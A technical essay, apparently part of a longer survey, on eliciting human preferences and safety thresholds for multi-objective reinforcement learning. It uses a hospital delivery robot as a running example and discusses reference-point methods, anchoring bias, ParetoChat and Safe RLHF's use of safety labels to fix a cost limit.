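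With a limit of 1 contact a week, the erratic robot is better. It scores 0.9, while the steady one breaks the limit every week and scores 0. A program could skip asking the hospital if one robot were at least as likely as the other to meet each possible limit. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the classical result that it guarantees at least as high an average utility for everyone who thinks more is never worse. Neither robot dominates the other, so somebody has to ask the hospital.

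With fixed weights the two scores are always equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With other utility functions they can differ, and the right one depends on how the person experiences the results. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately.

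The distinction also affects which policies are worth showing. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two. Treatment A gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). On average A gives (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates B. But A's product is 0 either way, and B's is 0.2025. A patient who will have the treatment once should choose B, but a program that shows only the Pareto front would never offer it.

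Röpke and colleagues therefore propose a larger shortlist, which excludes a policy only if another has a better distribution. They prove that this shortlist contains the whole Pareto front and, for two objectives, every policy that could be best for a certain class of risk-averse people. For people in this class, a gain on one objective is worth no more when the other is already high. The patient in the example isn't in this class, because extra comfort is worth more to them when the treatment works. Treatment B is still on the shortlist, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the best treatment for every such patient will be.

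Whether to randomise also depends on the choice of score. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example comparing a coin toss between two actions with a third action. The coin toss is best by the utility of the average (log 25 against log 16), but the third action is best by the average of the utility (log 16 against log 9). If the hospital maximises the average utility of single days, tossing a coin between P2 and P4 can never beat the better of the two, because the mix's score is the average of their scores.

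### How long is a run?

A hospital that objects to 6 contacts in a week may not mind 6 in a month, so the period is part of the preference. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulate three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. Exposure can harm a worker within a day, over a month, or through its average level over years. The utility functions fall steeply at exposures of about 25 units a day and 400 a month.

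An agent trained on daily utility tended to keep each worker on the task that suited their skill. By the paper's formula, the most experienced worker would then receive about 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over a 30-day month. An agent trained on the utility of each month rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily level. An agent trained on the utility of the average month protected two workers but left the least experienced one worse off, and an agent trained on all three timescales did this even more.

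Mertens and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. But their utility functions also add up the workers' safety, so protecting two workers can offset harm to the third. The experiment is a small illustration, with three training runs per method, but it shows that "stay below the limit" can mean quite different schedules, depending on the period the person has in mind.

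A limit on each run also makes the best action depend on what has already happened. A robot with 5 contacts by Thursday should take more care than one with none, even in the same corridor. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) handles this by tracking the totals so far, rounded to a grid, along with the state and the time left. The paper proves that the resulting policy is close to the best for smooth utility functions. A hard weekly limit isn't smooth, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

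Some preferences need both kinds of score. The hospital might want as many deliveries as possible, provided that at most one week in twenty has more than 5 contacts. Kim and colleagues write such goals as G(E[F(R)]), where F scores the totals R of each run and G combines the averages of those scores. F could record whether a week exceeded 5 contacts and how many deliveries it included, and G could weigh the two averages. Their learning method needs a smooth F, so F would need a slope in place of the jump at 5 contacts.

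### Learning weights by comparing whole policies

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, ask people to compare policies. They assume that the person has hidden non-negative weights w for k objectives, and that the program knows how the environment works. The person prefers π₁ to π₂ if w·V(π₁) exceeds w·V(π₂) by more than ε, and answers "indistinguishable" if the two values are within ε. Unlike the Gaussian-process model, this one assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

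A comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. To measure the difference, the method mixes policies with a policy of doing nothing, which must be worth zero on every objective. This requirement suits a commuter who stays at home, but it suits the hospital less well because a parked robot gets the best possible score on contacts.

The hospital could instead measure everything from an imaginary bad robot with the table's worst figures (6, 30, 60). As improvements on this robot, P1 is (5, 0, 0), P2 is (4, 18, 20) and P5 is (0, 26, 55). Suppose the hidden weights are the earlier 10, 1 and 1. P1 is then worth 50, P2 78 and P5 81. The method goes as follows:

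1. **Choose a benchmark.** The program finds the best policy for each objective and asks which of these the person likes most. P1 is best on contacts and P5 on both other objectives, and the hospital prefers P5. The benchmark has to be worth something to the person, or the program cannot measure other policies against it.
2. **Find the basis policies.** The program adds policies until their value vectors span all the attainable ones. The best policy for each objective may not be enough, and here P5 wins twice. The program therefore looks for directions that the chosen vectors don't cover, and takes the policy that reaches furthest in one of them. This adds P2 and P1 without any further questions.
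3. **Estimate the ratios.** The program asks whether the hospital would rather have P1 every week, or P5 in half of all weeks and the bad robot in the rest. That mix is worth 40.5, so the hospital prefers P1. With P5 in 75% of weeks, the mix is worth 60.75 and the hospital prefers the mix. At 62.5%, it is worth 50.6. If ε is 1 point, the hospital answers "indistinguishable", and the program estimates that P1 is worth 62.5% of P5. The same search takes five questions to put P2 at about 97% of P5.
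4. **Solve for the weights.** The two ratios give weights of about 10.1 to 1 to 1. The program then finds the best policy for these weights, which is P4.

This took nine questions. In general, the number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives, so doubling k slightly more than doubles the number of questions. Halving ε adds roughly one question per ratio.

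The guarantee on the final policy is weaker. Shao and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of ε, so halving the bound on the loss requires a person who can detect differences one-eighth as large. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of objectives in the basic version. A variant avoids this but requires someone to set a parameter in advance.

All of this depends on the person actually having weights for the objectives. A hospital with a weekly limit on contacts might refuse any mix that includes the bad robot, which has 6 contacts a week. The search would then produce a ratio that doesn't reflect an exchange rate.

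### Why one run from each policy may not be enough

Many methods instead show the person one run from each policy. Shao and colleagues object that these comparisons may not reveal which policy is better. In their example, one policy randomly produces good or bad runs, and another always produces mediocre ones. Suppose good and bad runs are equally likely, and a good run is worth 10, a bad one 0 and a mediocre one 4. The person prefers good to mediocre and mediocre to bad, and the random policy is better because its runs are worth 5 on average. If a mediocre run is worth 6 instead, the person gives the same answers, but the mediocre policy is better.

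The argument works for these runs and for answers without errors. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, how often they choose each run reflects the size of the gap. If the person has fixed weights, comparing many different runs would gradually narrow those weights down, much as "P2 over P4" did. So single runs can be enough to learn the weights, but the program needs a good variety of runs, which a policy may not produce.

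### A policy as a few weighted runs

A person cannot easily judge a policy written out as a list of states and actions. Shao and colleagues propose showing at most k + 1 runs, each with a percentage, chosen so that the weighted average of their values equals the policy's value vector. For a trip to the airport, a person might see that one route takes 40 minutes in 90% of cases and 3 hours in the other 10%, when there has been an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

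The route averages 54 minutes, so anyone who minds every extra minute equally should take it. Someone with a plane to catch may sensibly choose the subway instead. The display contains the information this person needs, but the learning method would treat their choice as evidence about weights, because its model allows no other explanation.

The limit of k + 1 comes from Carathéodory's theorem in geometry. With more than k + 1 runs, the program can always shift the percentages without changing their total or the average on any objective. It shifts them until one run's percentage reaches zero, drops that run and repeats until k + 1 remain. Since a policy may have a very large number of possible runs, the program starts with runs one step long. It then extends them one step at a time, cutting the set back to k + 1 after each step, until the runs are complete.

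Shao and colleagues prefer this to a random sample because a sample can miss rare events. If a disaster happens in 1% of weeks, a random sample of twenty weeks has about an 82% chance of missing it. If crashes are a separate objective and a policy sometimes crashes, a summary with the right average must include at least one run with a crash.

That protection is weaker when an objective adds up small harms and large ones. Take a robot with no contacts in 39% of weeks, 3 in 60% and 20 in 1%, which again averages 2. With contacts as the only objective, the summary has at most two runs, and both of these are valid:

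| Summary | Average contacts | Weeks that appear to exceed 5 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 contacts (33%), 3 contacts (67%) | 2 | None | 1% |
| 0 contacts (90%), 20 contacts (10%) | 2 | 10% | 1% |

One summary hides the disaster and the other makes it look ten times as common as it is. With all three of the hospital's objectives, a summary may have four runs, but the same distortion can happen if the policy produces more than four kinds of week. This matters a great deal to a person with a weekly limit, but not to one with fixed weights, who cares only about averages.

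Making "weeks above 5 contacts" a separate objective fixes this. The summary must then match the 1% as well, and only the true percentages for this robot's three kinds of week fit. But this works only if somebody thinks of the harm beforehand.

### Summaries of how a policy behaves

Other researchers summarise behaviour directly, partly to catch what the objectives leave out. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) point out that two water-management policies can have similar averages but very different risks of disaster. They run each policy 50 times and pick the five states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap in estimated future reward between the best and worst actions. They then group policies that are similar in both these states and their value vectors. A dangerous state is likely to be selected if the wrong action there greatly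 lowers the estimated future reward, but only if the state comes up in one of the 50 runs.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that flags pairs of policies with similar value vectors but unusually different behaviour, so that a person can inspect them. In one test, a simulated submarine could collect treasure on the left or the right of a map. Policies with almost the same value vectors went in opposite directions, which would matter if one side were hostile territory. Among 160 policies for a hopping robot, the method flagged a pair that differed obviously on video, with one robot lunging forward in large movements and the other staying more upright.

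There is some evidence that better summaries help people understand what agents do. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about summaries of how several agents worked together, and did better with a new type of summary than with a baseline. But the questions had right answers, so the study doesn't show whether people would also choose policies that suit them better.

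The number of runs still limits whether rare harms show up in the comparison. Mone and colleagues also use 50 runs per policy, and average them into a single description of its behaviour. A 20-contact week that happens in 1% of runs would be missing from all 50 about 60% of the time. If it appeared once, it would make up only a fiftieth of the average.

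## Kinds of threshold and how to ask for them directly

A hospital that fears rare bad weeks can state a limit directly, such as "no more than 5 contacts in any week", instead of waiting for a comparison that happens to show such a week. This takes one question instead of many, and an inspector can later check the robot's records against the answer. But people use the same words for different kinds of number, and an engineer who guesses the wrong kind may train a robot that doesn't do what the hospital wants. A manager who says "three contacts" may mean the most the hospital would ever accept, the point where further safety stops mattering, or only the result the hospital hopes for.

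### Five kinds of threshold

A threshold is any number at which the decision-maker starts to treat an objective differently. Five kinds matter for the robot, and each needs its own question.

| Kind | What the number means | A question that asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The objective must not cross this level | "What is the highest number of contacts you would accept, however many deliveries the robot made?" |
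| Saturation level | Improvement beyond this level no longer counts | "At what number of contacts would one contact fewer not be worth losing a single delivery?" |
| Aspiration level | The person hopes for this level but may not get it | "What number of contacts would you like to see, whether or not any robot can achieve it?" |
| Slack | The objective may fall this far below its best attainable value for the sake of less important ones | "How many more contacts than the safest possible robot would you accept to gain on blocked minutes or deliveries?" |
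| Tolerance | Differences between two options up to this size do not count | "How close must two robots be on contacts for you to ignore the difference?" |

A limit and a saturation level are easy to confuse because they often select the same policy. They can lead to different choices when no policy meets the threshold. Suppose only P4 and P5 are possible in a busier wing. A limit of 3 contacts rules out both, so the hospital gets no robot. If minimizing contacts is the first priority and saturates at 3, the hospital gets P4, because its 4 contacts are better than P5's 6.

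An aspiration level of 3 contacts does not rule out any option. If the hospital also hopes for 10 blocked minutes and 110 deliveries, P4 meets both of those levels and misses the contact level by one. A program could reasonably recommend P4, but that would be a serious mistake if the hospital had meant 3 as a limit.

The cutoff set by a slack moves with the best attainable value. In the robot's table, the best attainable value is 1 contact, so a slack of 2 permits 3 contacts and P3 is acceptable. If engineers find a safer policy with 0 contacts, the same slack permits only 2 and rules out P3, while a fixed limit of 3 still allows it. In a crowded building where even the safest policy has 5 contacts, the slack would permit 7, and the limit would rule out every policy. The hospital should give a limit if 3 is the most contacts patients will tolerate, and a slack if it wants to stay close to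 the safest policy available.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define slack by filtering the set of policies one objective at a time, in order of priority:

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

Π₀ contains all policies, Jᵢ(π) is the expected total that policy π earns on objective i, the maximum runs over the policies that survived the previous filter, and εᵢ is the slack. A claimed advantage of this method is that an engineer can put safety first without knowing beforehand how much safety is attainable.

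One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms applies a slack to each action instead of to the whole policy, so small losses add up. They prove that if each action may fall short of the best one by τ, the total loss on the most important objective can approach τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times τ. If the hospital offers a total slack of 2 contacts, counted with the same discounting, the engineer should enter 0.02 per action, because entering 2 could allow a loss of 200.

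A tolerance compares two options with each other, not with the best one. With a tolerance of 1 contact, the hospital treats P2 and P3 as equal on contacts and picks P3, which blocks corridors for half a minute less. A slack of 1 would exclude P3, because the best attainable value is 1 contact and P3 has 3. (Tolerances can also make preferences run in a circle.)

The names for thresholds vary between fields. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (Huber, Geiger and Sevaux, 2014) calls a minimum requirement a "reservation level" and contrasts it with an aspiration level. It adds that a decision-maker can typically state only one type of preference. If a form had five boxes for every objective, people would therefore probably make up several of the numbers. It is better to find out first which kind of number the person has in mind.

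### Two levels for one risk

British safety regulators use two thresholds for the same risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks above the upper threshold are unacceptable, and those below the lower threshold are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

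Risktec, a safety consultancy, lists the levels that hazardous industries generally use, as a person's risk of death per year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The upper level is a limit, and the lower one works roughly like a saturation level. Between them, further reductions still count, but a company may weigh them against the effort they take. Someone who asked only for "the acceptable risk" would get one number and miss this middle region, which for workers spans a factor of 1,000. A hospital could use the same structure, but it would need its own figures because these are for deaths and its table is for contacts. For example, it could refuse any robot with more than 4 contacts, ask for no improvement below 1, and require every practicable reduction in between.

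Risktec reports that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 a year because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups of workers already faced, so the limit partly describes existing practice. It is also less strict than it sounds, because a worker who spends 40 years at that level has about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

Publishing such numbers lets people argue about them. HSE wrote its document on tolerable risk after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines for the public, experts and Parliament to respond to. The argument continues. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to the way industry handles these levels.

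### The reference-point method

*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) presents a separate method for aspiration levels. It starts from the observation that people in organisations often look for a plan that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, rather than trying to maximise a utility function.

He pictured a boss who names an aspiration level for every objective and a staff who work out a plan. If the staff can meet all the levels with something to spare, they use their own judgment about the surplus. If they cannot meet them all, they come as close as possible. If the levels are only just attainable, they must propose a plan that matches them exactly. The boss then accepts the plan or changes the levels.

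In the reference-point method, a program takes the place of the staff. For the robot, it works like this:

1. The program shows the best and worst value of each objective. These are 1 and 6 contacts, 4 and 30 blocked minutes, and 115 and 60 deliveries.
2. The hospital names its aspiration levels, which together form the reference point. Suppose it hopes for 2 contacts, 10 blocked minutes and 100 deliveries.
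3. The program works out how far each policy falls short on each objective. It divides each shortfall by the objective's range (5, 26 and 55) so that contacts, minutes and deliveries become comparable.
4. It returns the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest.
5. The hospital accepts this policy or revises its levels, and the program repeats steps 3 and 4.

The shortfalls for (2, 10, 100) are as follows, with 0 for any level that a policy meets or beats:

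| Policy | Contacts | Blocked minutes | Deliveries | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| P3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| P4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| P5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The program returns P3, which narrowly misses all three levels. The hospital may now decide that the third contact is worse than the missing deliveries, and change its levels to (2, 12, 80). P2 meets these exactly, so the program returns it.

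Wierzbicki also has the program offer alternatives in each round. It measures the distance between the reference point and the result, then raises one aspiration at a time by that distance. After the first round, the distance is about 0.28 in scaled units. Raising the aspiration for contacts by that much leads to P2, raising the one for blocked minutes leads to P3 again, and raising the one for deliveries leads to P4. The hospital sees the alternatives on either side of P3 without guessing new numbers.

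The score behind the method is called an achievement function. Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, use a version that the program maximises:

s(V) = minᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − aᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − aᵢ)

V is the policy's value vector, with signs chosen so that more is always better, aᵢ is the aspiration level for objective i, and λᵢ is 1 divided by that objective's range. The first term is the negative of the worst shortfall. The second, multiplied by a very small number ρ, breaks ties. Without it, P3 would tie with an otherwise identical policy that blocks corridors for 12 minutes instead of 11.5, because both have a worst shortfall of 0.20 on contacts.

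The hospital can also use the best score, without the tie-breaker, to check whether it asked for too much. If the score is negative, no policy meets all the levels, and if it is positive, at least one policy beats them all. With levels of (5, 15, 85), for example, both P3 and P4 beat every level. The program returns P4 because its smallest surplus is 0.19, compared with 0.09 for P3. The program keeps maximizing the smallest surplus after every level is met, so an aspiration level is not a saturation level either.

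Wierzbicki proved that a person can reach any policy on the Pareto front by changing only the aspiration levels, even a policy in a dent that no weights can reach. For example, if the hospital enters P3's own values, (3, 11.5, 90), P3 has no shortfall. Every other policy has a positive worst shortfall, because it must be worse than P3 on at least one objective or it would dominate P3.

The method works without a finished list of policies. Dujardin and Chadès apply it to a Markov decision process about sea otters and the abalone they eat, both endangered. Each year for 20 years, managers choose among four actions, such as introducing otters or enforcing the ban on abalone poaching. A linear program searches over how often to take each action in each state and returns the plan that comes closest to the managers' desired numbers of both species.

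If the hospital accepts randomising, this kind of search can again find a mix of policies that beats P3. A robot that ran P4 on about 38% of days and P2 on the rest would have a worst shortfall of 0.15.

### Why the scaling matters

The hospital gave no weights, but dividing by the ranges in step 3 introduces them anyway. One contact counts as much as 5.2 blocked minutes or 11 deliveries, and nobody asked the hospital whether it agrees with these ratios.

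The ranges also depend on policies that the hospital would never choose. Suppose training turns up a reckless policy with 21 contacts, 3 blocked minutes and 120 deliveries. The ranges become 20, 27 and 60. A gap of two contacts now counts for only 0.10, so P4's worst shortfall drops from 0.40 to 0.10, while P3's drops only to 0.17. For the same aspirations of (2, 10, 100), the program now returns P4, which is less safe than the policy it returned before.

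Wierzbicki considers the scaling a secondary matter that a specialist can settle, since the boss can always correct the result by moving the levels. But nobody makes that correction if the hospital sets its levels once and the engineers reuse them for every new set of policies. Fixing the scale in advance, for example from 0 to 10 contacts, would at least stop irrelevant policies from changing the answer.

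### For and against asking directly

The best argument for asking directly is that the answers are in the units of the job. A nurse, a lawyer or a patients' group can read "at most 3 contacts per 1,000 trips" and disagree with it, and anyone with the robot's log can check whether it was kept. Neither is possible with a weight such as "ten points per contact". Dujardin and Chadès write that weights hide a person's real preferences, and that there is generally no answer to how much of one objective makes up for a loss on another. They also object that a formula fixed at the start leaves the decision-maker with nothing to do afterwards.

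However, people often don't know what is attainable. *Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared search algorithms that use a reference point with others that ignore it. Using a reference point did not always lead to good solutions near the desired values, partly because some points were badly placed. Revising the point during the search helped somewhat. These were computer experiments without human users, so they show that a badly chosen target can harm the search itself, apart from any effect on the person.

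People may also not know how a threshold affects the other objectives. With blocked minutes limited to 12, raising the contact limit from 2 to 3 gains the hospital 10 deliveries a day. Raising it from 3 to 4 gains 20, and from 4 to 5 gains none. Without these figures, a manager who says "3" may not know that allowing a fourth contact would add twice as many deliveries as allowing the third. But a manager who sees them may choose a policy instead of judging what is safe, and the resulting "limit" would be of little use when the table changes.

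*An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that naming levels is the easy part. In the study, 164 students in Málaga balanced economic, social and environmental goals, each using one of three methods. In the reference-point method, students set aspiration levels. In NIMBUS, they looked at a current solution and said which goals should improve and which could get worse, and by how much. E-NAUTILUS starts from a poor solution and improves all goals at once, so students did not have to give anything up along the way.

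| | Reference point | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 44 | 64 |
| Preferences were easy to provide (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.25 | 5.52 |
| First result reflected those preferences (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.34 | 4.97 |
| Had to work hard (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.84 |
| Satisfied with the final solution (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.68 | 5.14 |
| Described the final solution as similar to the one they had imagined | 7 | 17 | 26 |
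| Stopped because of failure or for miscellaneous reasons | 16 | 4 | 6 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found it to provide preferences, but they did on the other three ratings. Students could name aspiration levels without much trouble, but the results then disappointed them. One wrote, "I wanted to maximize the economic objective and it was impossible".

NIMBUS may have done better because it starts from an existing solution and asks for two kinds of threshold, an aspiration level for goals that should improve and a limit for goals that may get worse. Still, 43% of its users started over at least once, compared with 18% for the reference-point method. Afsar and colleagues suggest using E-NAUTILUS to explore and NIMBUS to settle the details. The students had no stake in the outcome and each group worked in a separate session, so the results are better evidence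 of how the methods feel to use than of whether they lead to good decisions.

### How people set levels, and where they start

Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, watched 72 management students in Helsinki choose among 33 washing machines and then among 43 homes. The machines differed in price, washing time and electricity use, and the homes differed on five criteria. In each round, a student set aspiration levels, and the program listed undominated options on the way from the current choice towards those levels. The student picked a favourite and could then set new levels or stop.

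The students stopped early, after an average of 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes. This could mean the method works quickly, but Korhonen and colleagues point to another explanation, from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. In that theory, people judge options as gains and losses relative to their current position, and give losses more weight. Once a student has a favourite, switching to any other undominated option means losing something.

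Some students also reversed a preference, choosing A over B after earlier choosing B over A. For washing machines 32% of students did this at some point, and for homes 18% did. One student chose a machine that cost $473 and had a washing time of 65 minutes, then switched in the next round to one that cost $395 and took 76 minutes, though both had been on the first screen. Most of the reversals were like this one and may only show that the student found the two options about equally good. Two of the researchers suspected that the students had not taken the task seriously, but when they tried it themselves, they reversed preferences too.

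The final choices are good evidence against assuming weights. Of the 72 students, 42 chose a washing machine that lies in a dent in the front, which a program that relied on weights could never have recommended. Such choices were far less common for homes, at 4 out of 71. This is partly because fewer of the available homes lay in dents, with 6 of the 24 undominated homes doing so compared with 12 of the 22 undominated machines.

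Every student began from the same machine, and the program filled in the best value of each criterion as the first aspiration level. Many students kept those values. Korhonen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this biased the results, but later studies give reason to suspect it did. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to a starting value anchoring.

In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), Buchanan and Corner gave people a problem with three objectives and two ways to solve it: a free search, in which they could look wherever they liked, and the Zionts–Wallenius method, which infers weights from a person's judgments and moves step by step to better solutions. The starting point influenced people's final solutions with the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in the free search. Buchanan and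 Corner suspect that a method's structure determines how strongly it anchors people. If so, anchoring should be fairly weak in the reference-point method, because a person can move the levels anywhere at any time, although someone who stops after two rounds makes little use of that freedom.

Anchoring also affects single numbers. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* describes an experiment with 320 people on midvalue splitting, in which an analyst asks for the level halfway in value between the worst and the best. For the robot, this is the number of contacts at which improving from 6 to that number is worth as much as improving from that number to 1. A starting point suggested by the analyst shifted people's answers and changed the overall value of the options. Offering an opposing starting point, or none, reduced the effect.

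Asking for weights does not avoid anchoring. In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei found it among university students who used SMART and Swing, two common techniques in which people rate the importance of objectives directly.

This is a problem for the reference-point method, because step 1 shows people the best and worst attainable values before they answer. The hospital may ask for the impossible if it doesn't see those values, but seeing them may pull its answer towards them. To reduce this effect, the hospital can write down its levels first, then look at what is attainable, and record any change and the reason for it. For a limit, the first answer should get extra weight, because what is safe for patients doesn't depend on what the engineers have built.

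### Asking in ordinary language

Language models can remove the need for forms. In *ParetoChat*, which Gökhan Ceyhan developed at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, the language model turns a request into a rule. It chooses both the type of rule (weights, a priority order, a reference point, or upper and lower bounds) and the numbers in it. It then explains the resulting solution and how it interpreted the request.

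Ceyhan compared *ParetoChat* with the reference-point method and NIMBUS on four types of standard test problem, with 30 runs for each method and setting. Another language model simulated the user, with a hidden utility function that it could access only by querying the score of each solution it was shown. This simulated user was shown 5 to 7 solutions on average with *ParetoChat* and 9 to 25 with the other methods. The number of requests was similar, and much of the difference in solutions shown arises because the other two methods can return several solutions per request, while *ParetoChat* returns one.

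The solutions were less reliable. *ParetoChat* was competitive on the smaller problems when the hidden utility function was a weighted sum, but it had the largest average loss on all four types of problem when the function was curved, so that improvements mattered less near the best value. On one with three objectives, its loss was 3.3% of the range of available utility, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method.

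Part of the trouble was that the simulated user stopped too soon. When Ceyhan made it continue for at least 15 rounds on the three-objective problem with a weighted sum, it found the best solution in 9 of 30 runs instead of 1, but had to look at nearly twice as many solutions. People may lack the patience for that, and they may answer less consistently than a program that can look up its own utility, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the system would serve a hospital.

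A small demonstration shows the risk of mistaking a limit for an aspiration level, which matters more for safety. A user choosing between delivery plans first saw one that cost €9,000, with an average delivery time of 36 minutes, and then asked for something "around 30 minutes". *ParetoChat* treated 30 as an aspiration level and returned a plan that averaged 34 minutes and cost €25,000. The user never saw the available plan that averaged exactly 30 minutes and cost €100,000. That suited this user, who wanted a balance and found even €25,000 too expensive. The 34-minute plan would have been wrong for a user who meant 30 minutes as a limit, and the wording of the request doesn't show which was meant.

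Ceyhan's safeguard shows the user how the system has translated each request, so that the user can correct it. This works only if the user can tell the possible translations apart. A hospital that asks for "around 3 contacts" would need to see in plain words whether the system will treat a fourth contact as undesirable but allowed, or as forbidden.

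## Inferring a safety limit from labels and comparisons

Some limits are hard to state as a number. A hospital can write "at most 3 contacts", but it may have no unit for how closely a robot may pass a patient on crutches, or how sharply it may brake beside a bed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, imagine a robot that serves food in a restaurant. Some diners feel secure when it comes within a foot or two, and others want it to keep further away. People who watch a recording can often still say whether it looked safe, or which of two recordings looked safer. From such answers, a program can try to learn a cost for each run of the robot and the level at which that cost becomes too high. (Sometimes the environment reveals the level without any people, as in Zuo and He (2025), *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, where the agent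 estimates unknown thresholds from samples it observes while acting.)

### Why rankings do not locate the limit

Let C(τ) be the safety cost of a run τ, with lower being better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person calls τ₁ safer than τ₂ is

σ(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The probability that a person prefers one run to another depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 10 to every run's cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the highest acceptable cost.

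Suppose ward A accepts up to 3 contacts a week and ward B accepts up to 5. A week's cost is its number of contacts minus the ward's limit. Weeks with 1, 4 and 6 contacts then have costs of −2, 1 and 3 for ward A, and −4, −1 and 1 for ward B. The differences in cost between weeks are the same for both wards, so both rank the weeks in the same order and make mistakes equally often when comparing them. But the week with 4 contacts exceeds only ward A's limit.

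A label of "safe" or "unsafe" supplies what is missing. Imagine a run τ₀ that is exactly at the limit and so has a cost of 0. Calling a run safe amounts to preferring it to τ₀, which gives

P(safe) = σ(C(τ₀) − C(τ)) = σ(−C(τ)).

For the week with 4 contacts, this is 27% in ward A and 73% in ward B, so a modest number of labels would be enough to tell the wards apart. Labels on runs near the limit are the most useful. Both wards would nearly always call a week without contacts safe, so asking about one reveals little.

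### Separate answers about helpfulness and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this imagined comparison to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from people's comparisons of its answers. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

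The helpfulness and safety rankings can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. A crowdworker who gives one overall ranking must decide how much each quality matters, and different people will decide differently. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave a single ranking. When they gave separate ones, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The gain is modest, and they still disagreed about safety in about a third of cases.

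The program learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings. It learned a cost from both the harmlessness rankings and the labels, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on a test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers. Many of the test questions were designed to provoke harmful answers, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. When Dai and colleagues replaced the learned cost with the output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved far less. The labels show where the limit is, and the rankings add information about how bad each answer is.

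The labels fixed the zero point of the cost, but they did not fix the rule that training enforced. Ideally, C would be at most 0 for every answer. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the mean instead:

E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The crowdworkers decided what counts as harmful, but the researchers set d by hand and so decided how much harm to tolerate. A larger d requires a lower mean cost, which should make harmful answers rarer.

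*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that a limit on the mean cost allows "safety compensation", in which very cautious answers to some questions can make up for harmful answers to others. For example, costs of −3 and 3 average to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

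### Nine safe runs and one disaster

A policy can break a limit on its mean cost even when every label is correct and most of its runs are labeled safe. Suppose the limit is 2, and nine of the policy's ten runs have a cost of 0 while the tenth has a cost of 50. A person who applies this limit to each run will label nine runs safe and one unsafe. But the mean cost is 5, so the policy breaks the limit.

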